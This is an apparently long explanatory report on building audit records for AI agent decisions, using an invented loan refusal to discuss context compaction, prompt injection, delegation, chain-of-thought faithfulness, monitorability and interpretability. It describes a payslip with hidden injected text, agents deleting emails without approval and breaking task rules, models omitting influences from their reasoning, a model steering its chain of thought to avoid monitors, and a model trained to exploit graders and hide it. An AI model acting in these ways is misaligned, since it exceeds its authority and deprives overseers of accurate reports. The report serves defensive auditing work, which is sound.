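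Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an open model in 100 test sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the user's restriction. The summary kept the restriction in 25 of the 100 sessions, so the agent deleted emails without approval in about 37% of the sessions where the restriction was lost and 8% of those where it was kept. When the researchers repeated the restriction in the next message, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

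How often summaries drop instructions depends heavily on the setting. In their wider tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such restrictions on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of users' constraints survived. Summaries dropped about 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. A reviewer who saw only the summary might conclude that the agent had pursued the right goal, and never learn that someone had limited what the agent could do.

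The remedy is to record the instructions present when the agent acted, as well as those it received at the start. This requires keeping each summary and a list of anything the software reloaded afterwards. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that Anthropic's coding agent reloads its system prompt and main project instructions from disk. It reloads rules for particular files only when it next opens a matching file. Wang and colleagues found that storing restrictions separately and adding them back after each summary preserved over 90% of them. The audit record could also include that stored list of restrictions as a ready-made field.

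### Documents that give instructions

Suppose an applicant hides a line of white text in a payslip telling the agent to treat the income as verified. The payslip should serve only as evidence, but a language model receives it as text alongside the lender's instructions and may follow the hidden line. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that an earlier version of the Model Spec ranked untrusted text last, below the platform, the developer, the user and the guidelines.

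Tallam proposes software that checks each planned action against the agent's authority and blocks anything beyond it, regardless of what the document contains, so the protection does not rely on detecting the hidden instruction. This would stop the agent from transferring money, but not from recommending approval, which is within its authority. The lender therefore needs to keep the full text extracted from each document and label it as untrusted. An investigator could then find the hidden instruction, although its presence would not prove that it had influenced the recommendation.

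### Authority passed from one agent to another

The scoring service in the loan case might log only the agent's account as its caller. Tallam argues that existing authorisation systems commonly reduce a chain of delegation to its most recent caller in this way. The alternative is to keep the whole chain and let an agent do only what every member of the chain may do. If a loan officer may score applications but not email applicants, an agent acting for that officer may not email them either, even if the agent's own account permits it.

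A valid credential is poor evidence that an agent was authorised to act. *Artificial Id* (2026) recommends recording which agent started an action, which delegation covered it, which tool or credential it used, and what changed as a result. The PROV format already has a relation for delegation, `actedOnBehalfOf`. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a reviewer can rebuild the full chain by following these links from one agent to the next.

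The links must also be hard to forge. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested a simulated healthcare reimbursement process with four parties. Their design rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack. The remaining test showed that the design did not check whether authority narrowed as one party passed it to the next. In a separate experiment, an authorised intermediary changed the stated authority and still produced valid evidence, because it held the secret key the parties shared to authenticate such statements. A reviewer would have found an intact record of a permission nobody gave. The paper concludes that stronger systems need delegations whose origin others can verify, which a shared key cannot provide.

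### The objective given and the objective learned

Even a complete record of instructions and authority shows only what people asked the system to do. Developers train models by rewarding certain results, and a model may learn to pursue something that merely tended to earn the reward. For example, training that rewards completed forms could produce an agent that enters a plausible income when it should report that it can't read the payslip. The lender's instructions would look the same whether or not the agent had learned to do this.

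Salle and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of such a gap. They asked agents to rebuild existing programs without copying them or using the internet. Some agents broke these rules, starting before the first compaction, when the rules were still in their context, so lost instructions cannot explain why the cheating started. A learned preference for high scores might explain it, but so might a misreading of the rules. Looking for a model's hidden objectives takes separate experiments. The field in the audit record is best labelled "objective given" so that nobody mistakes it for a finding about the model.

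### The objective and authority fields for the loan decision

The lender could add these fields to record LN-04417. The details are again invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective given | "Assess whether the applicant can afford the loan. Recommend approval, a smaller loan or refusal." |
| System prompt | Instructions 12, in force since 2 March 2026; written by the automation team; full text and hash attached |
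| Business rules | Lending rules 7; refuse below 0.65, a threshold the credit risk committee set in January 2026 to limit expected defaults |
| Request | Online application for €20,000; form and payslip labelled as untrusted text |
| Order of priority | Lending rules, then system prompt, then request |
| Delegation | Head of consumer lending to loan officer to agent; the agent may read documents, request scores and recommend, but not decide |
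| Approval | Head of consumer lending approved instructions 12 on 27 February 2026 for loans up to €25,000 |
| Conflict | Lending rules 7 require two separate readings of the income; instructions 12 require one |
| Resolution | Waiver by the head of credit risk, for loans up to €25,000 until 30 April 2026; reason: long waiting times |
| Instructions lost during the task | None; no compaction took place |

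An outside auditor can now see that the lender's rules normally required a second reading of the income, but that the head of credit risk had suspended this check for loans of this size. A second reading might not have caught the mistake, since the same model could have read €2,400 both times. But if the record had contained only "instructions 12", the auditor would have seen that the agent followed its instructions without seeing that those instructions departed from the lender's own rules.

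## Recording the alternatives considered and the reasons given

The lender's instructions gave the agent three possible recommendations: approval, a smaller loan or refusal. It recommended refusal, and a reviewer may well ask whether it considered the other two. Its chain of thought mentions a smaller loan and also requesting another document, which was not one of the three. The record shows only that the agent wrote about these two options, though most people would say it considered them.

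### Three kinds of alternative

An "alternative" can mean an option that a program listed and scored, an option that a model mentioned in its text, or an output that the model could have produced but didn't. Each needs a different recording method.

When ordinary software chooses from a list of options, it can record all of them, because it must hold the list to choose from it. The record should include every option, its score or the result of each rule, and the reason for rejecting it. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design for fields such as healthcare billing, in which agents can only propose changes and a central program decides whether to accept them. When the program rejects a proposal, it records which rule the proposal would have broken, in a ledger that allows additions but no deletions. The ledger does not include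 ideas that an agent drops before proposing them.

The lender has to keep the chain of thought to preserve the options that a model mentioned. Other fields help show how far the agent investigated those options. Record LN-04417 contains only one call to the scoring service, for the full €20,000, so the agent mentioned a smaller loan without checking whether one would pass. The lender could fix this by having its software score two or three smaller amounts whenever the full amount fails. The record would then list a smaller loan as an option in every such case, even if the agent didn't mention it.

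A normal record doesn't show what else the model could have produced, but one way for the lender to estimate this is to store token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Some providers return the highest of these probabilities, and the lender could store them for the point where the recommendation appears, for example 0.97 for "refuse" and 0.02 for "smaller". These probabilities can exaggerate how settled the decision was. If the agent has just written that the score is too low and it should refuse, "refuse" is almost certain to follow, even if the agent would often have written something else when rerun from a few sentences earlier.

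Repeated sampling avoids that problem. The lender runs the whole task many times on the recorded inputs and counts how often the agent makes each recommendation. Rare outcomes take many runs to detect. An outcome with a probability of 5% has about a 40% chance of appearing at least once in 10 runs, and a 92% chance in 50. The count matters to an applicant whose result may have been partly luck, but it doesn't show that the agent weighed the other outcomes when it made the original recommendation.

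### The Brain API comparison

In September 2026 Chernov, an independent researcher, tested how much a list of rejected candidates adds to a record. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes software that sits between a request and the services that could carry it out. The software lists the candidates, removes those that break a policy, ranks the rest and saves what Chernov calls a decision artifact. In one example, a compliance officer asks for a report on a dataset. The record names the program chosen to write the report and two that were rejected, the first because it was not trusted enough and the second because it would have broken a rule about where the data may be processed.

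Chernov compared these records with the log of an admission controller, a program that receives one proposed action and admits or rejects it. The test used ten decisions based on a public library of policies for managing computer clusters. For each decision, Chernov asked which of six questions an auditor could answer from the record alone.

| Auditor's question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
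|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which service carried it out? | Yes | No |
| What else did the system consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected alternative? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an alternative available that complied with policy? | Yes | No |
| Can the auditor derive the decision again and check it? | Yes | No |

On average, the decision artifact contained answers to 6.0 of the six questions and the admission log to 2.0. The policies and the correct verdicts came from the public library, but Chernov built the system and chose the questions. Most of the gap follows from the choice of questions. An admission controller never receives a list of alternatives, as Chernov acknowledges, so its log could not contain answers to the questions about them. The prototype also got full marks although it fully recorded only three of the seven things that Chernov's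 definition requires. It kept no information about the circumstances at the time of the decision, which none of the questions covered.

Answering the last question requires no judgement. Chernov took the highest-ranked candidate that had passed the policies and checked whether it was the one the system had chosen. This worked for all ten decisions without access to the original inputs. Because the check doesn't use those inputs, it can't detect an error in them, so it would confirm the lender's refusal.

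### Counterfactual tests

In a counterfactual test, someone changes one input and nothing else, then runs the decision again. If the result changes, that input mattered. A replay keeps every input as recorded.

The test is simplest for the lender's scoring model, which always returns the same score for the same data. A single rerun is therefore enough to show that the income figure decided whether the application reached the threshold, since changing it to €4,200 raised the score from 0.61 to 0.72. The investigator can also estimate the income at which the result changes. The extra €1,800 raised the score by 0.11, and the application was 0.04 short, so if the score rose evenly, it would reach 0.65 at an income of about €3,050 (€2,400 plus 0.04/0.11 of €1,800). Many models don't respond evenly, so the investigator should test several values around that point before giving the figure to anyone.

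The agent needs a more careful test because a language model can give different answers to the same input. It also received two related facts, the income and the score, and its stated reason for the refusal was that the income was too low for the amount. To find out which fact affected the decision, the investigator could change one at a time and run each version 50 times. The results here are invented.

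| Version | Income shown to the agent | Score shown to the agent | Refusals in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | €2,400 | 0.61 | 48 |
| Income changed | €4,200 | 0.61 | 47 |
| Score changed | €2,400 | 0.72 | 3 |

Judging by these numbers, the agent followed the score. The fall from 48 refusals to 3 is very unlikely to be chance, though the difference of one refusal between the first two versions could easily be. The income mattered because it lowered the score, and there is no sign that the agent weighed it separately. The agent's stated reason cites a factor that did affect the outcome, but is misleading about how.

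The investigator must supply the recorded figures in every run and not let the agent read the payslip afresh. Otherwise the agent might read €4,200 correctly this time, and the recommendation would change for a reason that had nothing to do with the test. (How often the agent misreads this payslip is worth a separate test.)

Counterfactual tests also require the same model version that made the decision, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time someone complains. Changing one input can produce an inconsistent application, such as one with a doubled salary but the same tax deduction, and the inconsistency itself may change the model's output.

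### How often the chain of thought omits an influence

Researchers use the same method to test the chain of thought. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint added, and select the cases where the hint changed the answer. Then they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If it doesn't, it has left out something that affected the answer.

The best-known experiments of this kind are Anthropic's, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises them and repeats the design on other models. Anthropic's researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects:

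- an expert's opinion;
- a claim that the model had given a certain answer before;
- a visual pattern pointing to one option;
- hidden data that appeared to contain the answer;
- information about how an automated grader would mark the question;
- an answer obtained through unauthorised access.

When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long, detailed record may still be incomplete. In another experiment, training rewards increased the models' use of the hints, but their chains of thought mentioned this use in fewer than 2% of cases.

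Young gave hints of the same six types to 12 models whose weights are public. All the hints pointed to wrong answers, and they changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Models were least likely to acknowledge a claim about their own earlier answer (35.5%) or an expert's opinion (53.9%), and most likely to acknowledge an answer from unauthorised access (79.4%). If this pattern holds outside multiple-choice tests, a previous refusal on file or a colleague's note advising against a loan would be among the influences that a lender's AI agent is most likely to leave out.

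An audit record should not use any single percentage from this research as a measure of reliability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59% for the same model, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young used more explicit hints than Anthropic and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the two tests. Even on identical responses, Young's two scoring methods gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

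In Young's study, a simple keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the short answers could also lack room for it. Either way, a lender that stored only the agent's final explanation would lose most references to such influences.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also give unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and changes its reasoning to suit each.

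A hint test detects only one of the three kinds of failure that Davies and Bearman (2026) distinguish in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. It may need to write at length to reach the answer, even though the words do not describe the computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words, which researchers call steganography. To test for the last two, researchers alter or remove parts of the text, or paraphrase it, and see whether the model still reaches the same answer.

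*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains the logic behind such tests. Reasoning is faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the written text, rather than through a shortcut that bypasses it. The text should therefore be enough to determine the answer, and the model should use it. If an investigator deletes every mention of the score from the agent's reasoning and the agent still refuses the loan just as often, the deleted sentences probably did not affect the decision, and the agent may have taken the score directly from the prompt.

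### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

Reviewers often need less than a faithful account, and may only want to know whether a particular influence was present or a particular rule was broken. Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor (a person or another model) can work this out from the chain of thought.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains the newest detailed results. OpenAI gave Astra a range of tasks and had a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what Astra had done. In some tests the researchers changed something in the task, and the monitor had to identify whether the change had influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI scored the monitor on catching the behaviour and avoiding false alarms. Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's for most lengths of text.

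Most of the decline occurred because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and frequently lacked the evidence the monitor needed. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought, except in two sets of tests. In those tests, the change in the task shifted Astra's answers across many runs, but each chain of thought gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change. A reviewer who read one of these chains of thought would find nothing wrong, and could easily miss the influence even after rerunning the task once.

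Astra's visible output was more informative than Sol's. In one of those two sets, which concerned patients' opinions in health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often. But a monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

Astra can also control its chain of thought when instructed, for example by avoiding certain words. With texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it succeeded in 60.9% of attempts, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI asked it to, but OpenAI found no evidence that it could hide complex reasoning in unrelated text. The lender has not asked its agent to hide anything, so the finding about shorter texts is more relevant here. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

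A model's reasoning may be short because it didn't need to write more, rather than because it was concealing something. Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, measured what models can do without writing any reasoning. Their measure is the time a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. This has doubled roughly every year for six years and exceeded three minutes for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's system card, the UK's AI Security Institute later measured 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol on competition mathematics, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Comparing a score with a threshold takes a person a few seconds, so a current model could do it without writing any reasoning, and the reviewer would then have only the inputs and outputs.

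### Why imperfect reasoning is still worth keeping

The usual reply to this evidence is that an incomplete text can still be useful. METR, which evaluates AI models, argued in a 2025 post that the chain of thought "may be highly informative" despite being unfaithful. As Young describes the argument, the text need not match the model's internal computation as long as it correlates with the behaviour a reviewer cares about.

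In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, even with the decline in Astra. Davies and Bearman also report that OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the July 2026 attack by its agents on the software company Hugging Face if the monitoring had been running.

Researchers can measure how much the text helps. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a score based on how well an observer predicts a model's decisions on related inputs:

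gain = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose an auditor correctly predicts the agent's recommendations on altered loan applications 70% of the time before reading its chain of thought and 85% after. The gain is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5, so reading the text halved the auditor's errors. Davies and Bearman cite a study of 18 leading models in which Mayne and colleagues conclude that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour.

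*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) accepts that imperfect text can be useful but warns that proof of faithfulness does not prove a monitor will succeed. A monitor can fail even when the reasoning is faithful if the task is too hard for it. The paper recommends that any claim about monitorability state the kind of monitor it applies to and the comparison made.

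On balance, the lender should keep the text. If the agent wrote that it relied on a colleague's note, that is a strong reason to investigate. But the reviewer can't conclude that the note had no effect just because the text doesn't mention it.

### When the provider withholds the reasoning

A lender that rents its model may never receive the full chain of thought, because some providers withhold it for commercial and safety reasons. The lender may instead get a summary, or an encrypted block that its software can send back to the provider in the next step but cannot read. Even specialist testers can lack access. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, had to compare it with GPT-5.5 because Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

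The lender can still record a good deal:

- the summary, with a label making clear that it is not the original text;
- the encrypted block exactly as received, in case the provider can and will decrypt it for an investigation;
- the provider's identifier for the request, so that the provider can look for its own copy;
- the model version, the reasoning setting and, if the provider reports it, the number of reasoning tokens;
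- every document, tool call, tool result and final answer, none of which depends on the provider's willingness to share the reasoning.

The record should also show whether an empty reasoning field means that the model wrote no reasoning, the provider withheld it, or a summary failed to arrive. The AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing during long simulated cyberattacks. A token count can help, since a count of 900 with no summary means the model wrote something the lender did not receive.

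A summary of the model's reasoning is weaker evidence than the original because the lender can't tell what it leaves out. Counterfactual tests are more useful because they need only inputs and outputs, so they work just as well when the reasoning is secret. The lender should therefore make sure its contract lets it run these tests on the same model version for as long as applicants can complain.

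A lender can also consult the provider's published tests, but these are hard to compare. Davies and Bearman reviewed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none of the companies covered all five indicators they recommend. The companies also use different methods, and outsiders can't easily repeat the tests. Davies and Bearman want providers to give qualified third parties, such as accredited researchers and governments, access to the original reasoning. That might help an auditor or a regulator, but an ordinary lender would probably not qualify.

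### Labelling each reason

The lender's record will contain reasons from several sources that can look equally authoritative, so each reason should be labeled by the evidence behind it. A reason is "observed" if software other than the model logged it as part of the decision, "tested" if somebody changed the factor and measured the effect, and "stated" if the model's own text is the only source. The entry for a tested reason should include the model version, the number of runs and the result.

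Here are the entries for LN-04417, with the results of the invented tests:

| Reason | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The score was below the threshold | The rules software compared 0.61 with 0.65 | Observed |
| The income figure lowered the score | The scoring model returned 0.72 with €4,200 in place of €2,400 | Tested, 1 run |
| The agent followed the score | Refusals fell from 48 to 3 in 50 runs when the score changed to 0.72 | Tested, 50 runs per version |
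| "The income is too low for this amount" | The agent's final answer | Stated |
| "A smaller loan would still be hard to repay" | The agent's chain of thought; no call to score a smaller amount | Stated |
| "Another document would delay the decision" | The agent's chain of thought | Stated |

The labels describe the evidence for a reason but don't guarantee that the reason is correct. The first reason in the table is labeled observed, yet it rests on a misread income. If someone later tests a stated reason, the result should go in a new entry, as with the recalculated score, even if the test finds no effect.

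On the day of the refusal, only the first reason had a label better than "stated". If the applicant had asked why the lender did not offer her €10,000 instead, the lender would have had to answer that the agent wrote a reason but never checked it.

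## Recording which parts of the system produced the decision

None of the reasons in record LN-04417 explains where the €2,400 figure came from. To find out, an investigator must know which components contributed to the decision and what each one passed to the next. A component may be a retrieved document, a tool, a second model or a structure inside the language model. Components outside the language model are much easier to record, because they exchange data that ordinary software can copy.

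### Components outside the model

The record already contains component versions, tool calls with their results, and instructions to sub-agents. It also needs each sub-agent's answer and, for each retrieved document, both the passage the agent received and the file it came from.

Filters are easy to leave out of an audit record. If a privacy filter had blacked out part of the payslip before the agent opened it, the agent's trace would show only the remaining text. The filter therefore has to log both what it received and what it let through.

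A list of components doesn't show an investigator how they connect. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, represents an agent's run as a graph. Some nodes are artifacts, such as documents or scores, which have content. Others are steps, which have an actor and a time. Labelled links show which artifacts each step used and which it generated. An ordinary log often puts a tool call, its parameters and its result in one entry, while the graph separates them so that a reviewer can follow each value.

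| Step | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the payslip | Payslip showing €4,200 | Income of €2,400 |
| Scoring model runs | Income of €2,400; loan of €20,000 | Score of 0.61 |
| Rules software checks the score | Score of 0.61; threshold of 0.65 | "Below threshold" |
| Agent makes a recommendation | Income, score and result of the check | Recommendation to refuse |
| Officer confirms | Recommendation, as shown on the screen | Refusal |

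The investigator starts at the bottom and works upwards, comparing each step's input with its output. The refusal matches the recommendation, the recommendation fits the failed check, and 0.61 is below 0.65. When rerun with an income of €2,400, the scoring model returns 0.61 again. Only the top row fails the comparison, because the payslip shows a different income. The links can also be followed downwards. If the lender had reused the extracted income for a credit card application, the investigator could trace it from the payslip to that decision too.

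The graph accurately traces the €2,400 to the payslip, but it doesn't show whether the agent read the payslip correctly. Wang and colleagues call this kind of link derivation and distinguish it from support, where one piece of evidence justifies another. The wrong income figure influenced the refusal even though nothing in the payslip supported that figure.

Wang and colleagues also recommend recording how each link got into the graph. The software running the agent can log what a step used and generated. A person or model may infer a link later, for instance by rerunning the decision with a changed input. The weakest links are those the agent declares, such as a citation in its answer. These three kinds of link fit well with labelling reasons as "observed", "tested" and "stated". The graph shows that the agent had both the income and the score when it recommended refusal, but only the repeated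 runs revealed that it followed the score.

*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the PROV format to agents. When a tool depends on a language model's output, its software adds a link from the tool's run to the relevant model call. In the lender's case, the link would connect the scoring request to the call in which the agent read the payslip. Developers have to add the supplied code to their tools and model calls, so the record would have a gap wherever they missed one.

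There is little evidence yet on how well such graphs work from end to end. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain, though they selected works by following citations from 15 starting points, and no second person independently checked their coding. A lender could test its own graph by planting a wrong figure in a practice application and asking a colleague to trace it.

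### Dividing a score among its inputs

The graph treats the scoring model as a single box. Feature attribution goes a step further by estimating how much each input contributed to the score. SHAP, one of the methods mentioned earlier, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation among the participants. The share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

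where *n* is the number of inputs and the sum covers every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have reference values, such as those of a typical applicant. In effect, the method switches the inputs from the reference values to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each input causes.

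Suppose the scoring model has only two inputs, and the reference applicant earns €3,800 a month and wants to borrow €10,000. The first three scores below are invented for the example.

| Income | Loan amount | Score |
|---|---|---|
| €3,800 | €10,000 | 0.78 |
| €2,400 | €10,000 | 0.66 |
| €3,800 | €20,000 | 0.70 |
| €2,400 | €20,000 | 0.61 |

Changing the income lowers the score by 0.12 if it is changed first and by 0.09 if it is changed second, so its share is the average, −0.105. The same calculation gives the loan amount a share of −0.065. Together, the two shares account for the whole 0.17 difference in score between the reference applicant and this one.

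Suppose the model had received the correct income of €4,200 and would then have given a score of 0.80 with the smaller loan and 0.72 with the larger one. The income would raise the score by 0.02 in either order, so its share would be +0.02. The original share of −0.105 accurately described a calculation that used the wrong income.

The shares always add up to the difference in score, so a correct total doesn't show whether they are useful. A counterfactual test of the inputs with the largest shares is a better check. The record also has to include the reference values, because the shares depend on them. If the reference applicant had earned €2,400, income would have received a share of zero.

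The result takes little space to store, at one number per input. Computing it exactly can take a long time, because each extra input doubles the number of combinations. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample or uses the model's structure to shorten the calculation.

### Looking inside the language model

The agent's language model processes text in layers. For each token, a layer takes a vector (a long list of numbers), adds something to it and passes the result on. These vectors are the activations that researchers most often examine, and many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the vector space.

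A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one chosen concept in a model's activations. A regulator worried about discrimination might commission one to detect the applicant's sex. Its accuracy on new applications would show whether the model encodes this information, but not that the agent used it, because a probe can detect information that the model ignores.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggests how wide that gap can be. They gave a Claude model 90 questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, such as working out that a description referred to China. They built a simple probe for each intermediate concept, then split each probe into the part made up of directions associated with words the model might say, which was roughly 10–15% of the probe by variance, and the remainder.

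When the researchers replaced the small, word-related part with its counterpart for another concept, such as France, the answer changed to match in 61% of cases. Replacing the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when they held the word-related part fixed. So most of what these probes detected had little direct effect on the answer. Anyone who found that a probe could identify an applicant's sex would need to run a similar intervention before treating that result as evidence of discrimination.

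A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of features, without anyone choosing a concept in advance, and rebuilds each activation vector from a small number of them. Researchers check how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original, then name each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. A close match doesn't prove that the names are right. For example, a feature labelled "low income" might also respond to part-time work.

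The dictionary may also lack the concept a reviewer cares about. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, warn that its coverage can have unpredictable gaps. The absence of a "low income" feature would therefore be weak evidence that the agent ignored the income. Many of the features in the dictionary would also matter little to a loan reviewer. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction were aligned with the word-related directions, and that the rest were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping.

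An attribution graph connects such features into a diagram of one computation, from the input tokens to the output. Each link is weighted by how strongly one feature contributed to the next. To check a graph, researchers suppress or strengthen a feature and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The method's developers estimated in 2025 that it gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The rate would probably be lower for a loan file, which has several documents and thousands of words.

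Part of the problem is that the dictionary misses some of the model's computation. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a LessWrong post on simplifying these graphs, reports results for two simple questions about capital cities. On average, about 53% of the influence on the output passed through identified features, and the rest passed through error terms, which represent everything unexplained. A more lenient measure, the share of each node's input that the graph explains, averaged 83%. Both questions are standard demonstrations of the method, and an outside auditor who had to explain a disputed refusal could not choose such an easy case.

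### Putting activations into words

Gurnee and colleagues developed a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, that turns an activation into a ranked list of words. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activation would affect the model's final layer at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand sample prompts to get a matrix, J, and then compute

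word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here *h* is the activation, and W is the model's own matrix for converting its final vector into a score for each token. The "norm" step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked words are the ones this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point.

In one test, the researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

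A broader test swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of question, and succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swapping countries worked best and swapping number words worked poorly, so the method may not work well for a loan decision that depended on an income and a score.

The lens also misses a lot. The word-related directions active at any moment never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, and the model could do many routine tasks without them. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and internally replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then said the language was French when asked, but still wrote fluent Spanish when told to continue the passage. If comparing a score with a threshold is similarly routine for the lender's agent, the lens might show nothing about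 it.

Even a clear list of words, such as "income", "low" and "refuse", may not show how the model connected them. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and concepts that need more than one token may not appear properly. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens is useful for flagging transcripts, but do not claim that monitoring it would be enough to catch misbehaviour.

One of their results is relevant to the difference between the objective an organisation gives a model and the one the model learns. They examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems grading it, and to conceal that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens lists even when somebody asked it to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without that training. This is promising, but the researchers knew what to look for, and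 a lender's auditor would not.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, describes a small reproduction on an open model. This is some evidence that the technique works on other models, but it doesn't confirm the success rates.

A natural language autoencoder produces sentences instead of a list. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the activation. Their finished autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

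The method has helped with real investigations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's first language being Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired English prompts with foreign-language answers. They could then verify the explanation in the data rather than trust the descriptions.

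Descriptions can also be wrong. In another case, the model appeared to plan to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted it back into an activation and used the difference to steer the model. This changed the rhyme about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives Anthropic's accuracy rates for the Opus 4.6 version. Claims about the theme of the text were plausible 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about a person, place or other entity and 24% for claims about a detail. The applicant's monthly income is a detail, so a description might correctly indicate that the model was processing a low income and still give a figure that appears nowhere in the file.

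The post also reports a more troubling experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The experimenters first trained an autoencoder on deliberately false descriptions, then trained it to reconstruct activations. Afterward, 99.3% of its claims were implausible, yet it recovered 68% of the variance, close to the 70% recovered by a version that started from honest descriptions. Even in the honest version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reconstruction training. The experimenters used a smaller model and less data than Anthropic did, so the exact rates may not carry over. But the result shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't by itself make a description trustworthy, and an audit record should never include such a description without an independent check.

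### What it would cost to store activations

Methods for reading activations may improve, which is an argument for keeping the activations themselves. Consider a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. One vector per layer takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.3 MB for each token. The table gives approximate sizes for a decision with 10,000 tokens, including the documents and the agent's own text.

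| What the organisation stores | Size |
|---|---|
| Text | 40 KB |
| One layer's vector for one token | 16 KB |
| One layer's vectors for every token | 164 MB |
| All 80 layers' vectors for every token | 13 GB |

The full set of vectors is more than 300,000 times the size of the text. At 1,000 decisions a day, the lender would accumulate about 2.4 petabytes in six months, the minimum period for keeping logs under the AI Act. The vectors would still leave out some intermediate results within each layer, which an attribution graph may need.

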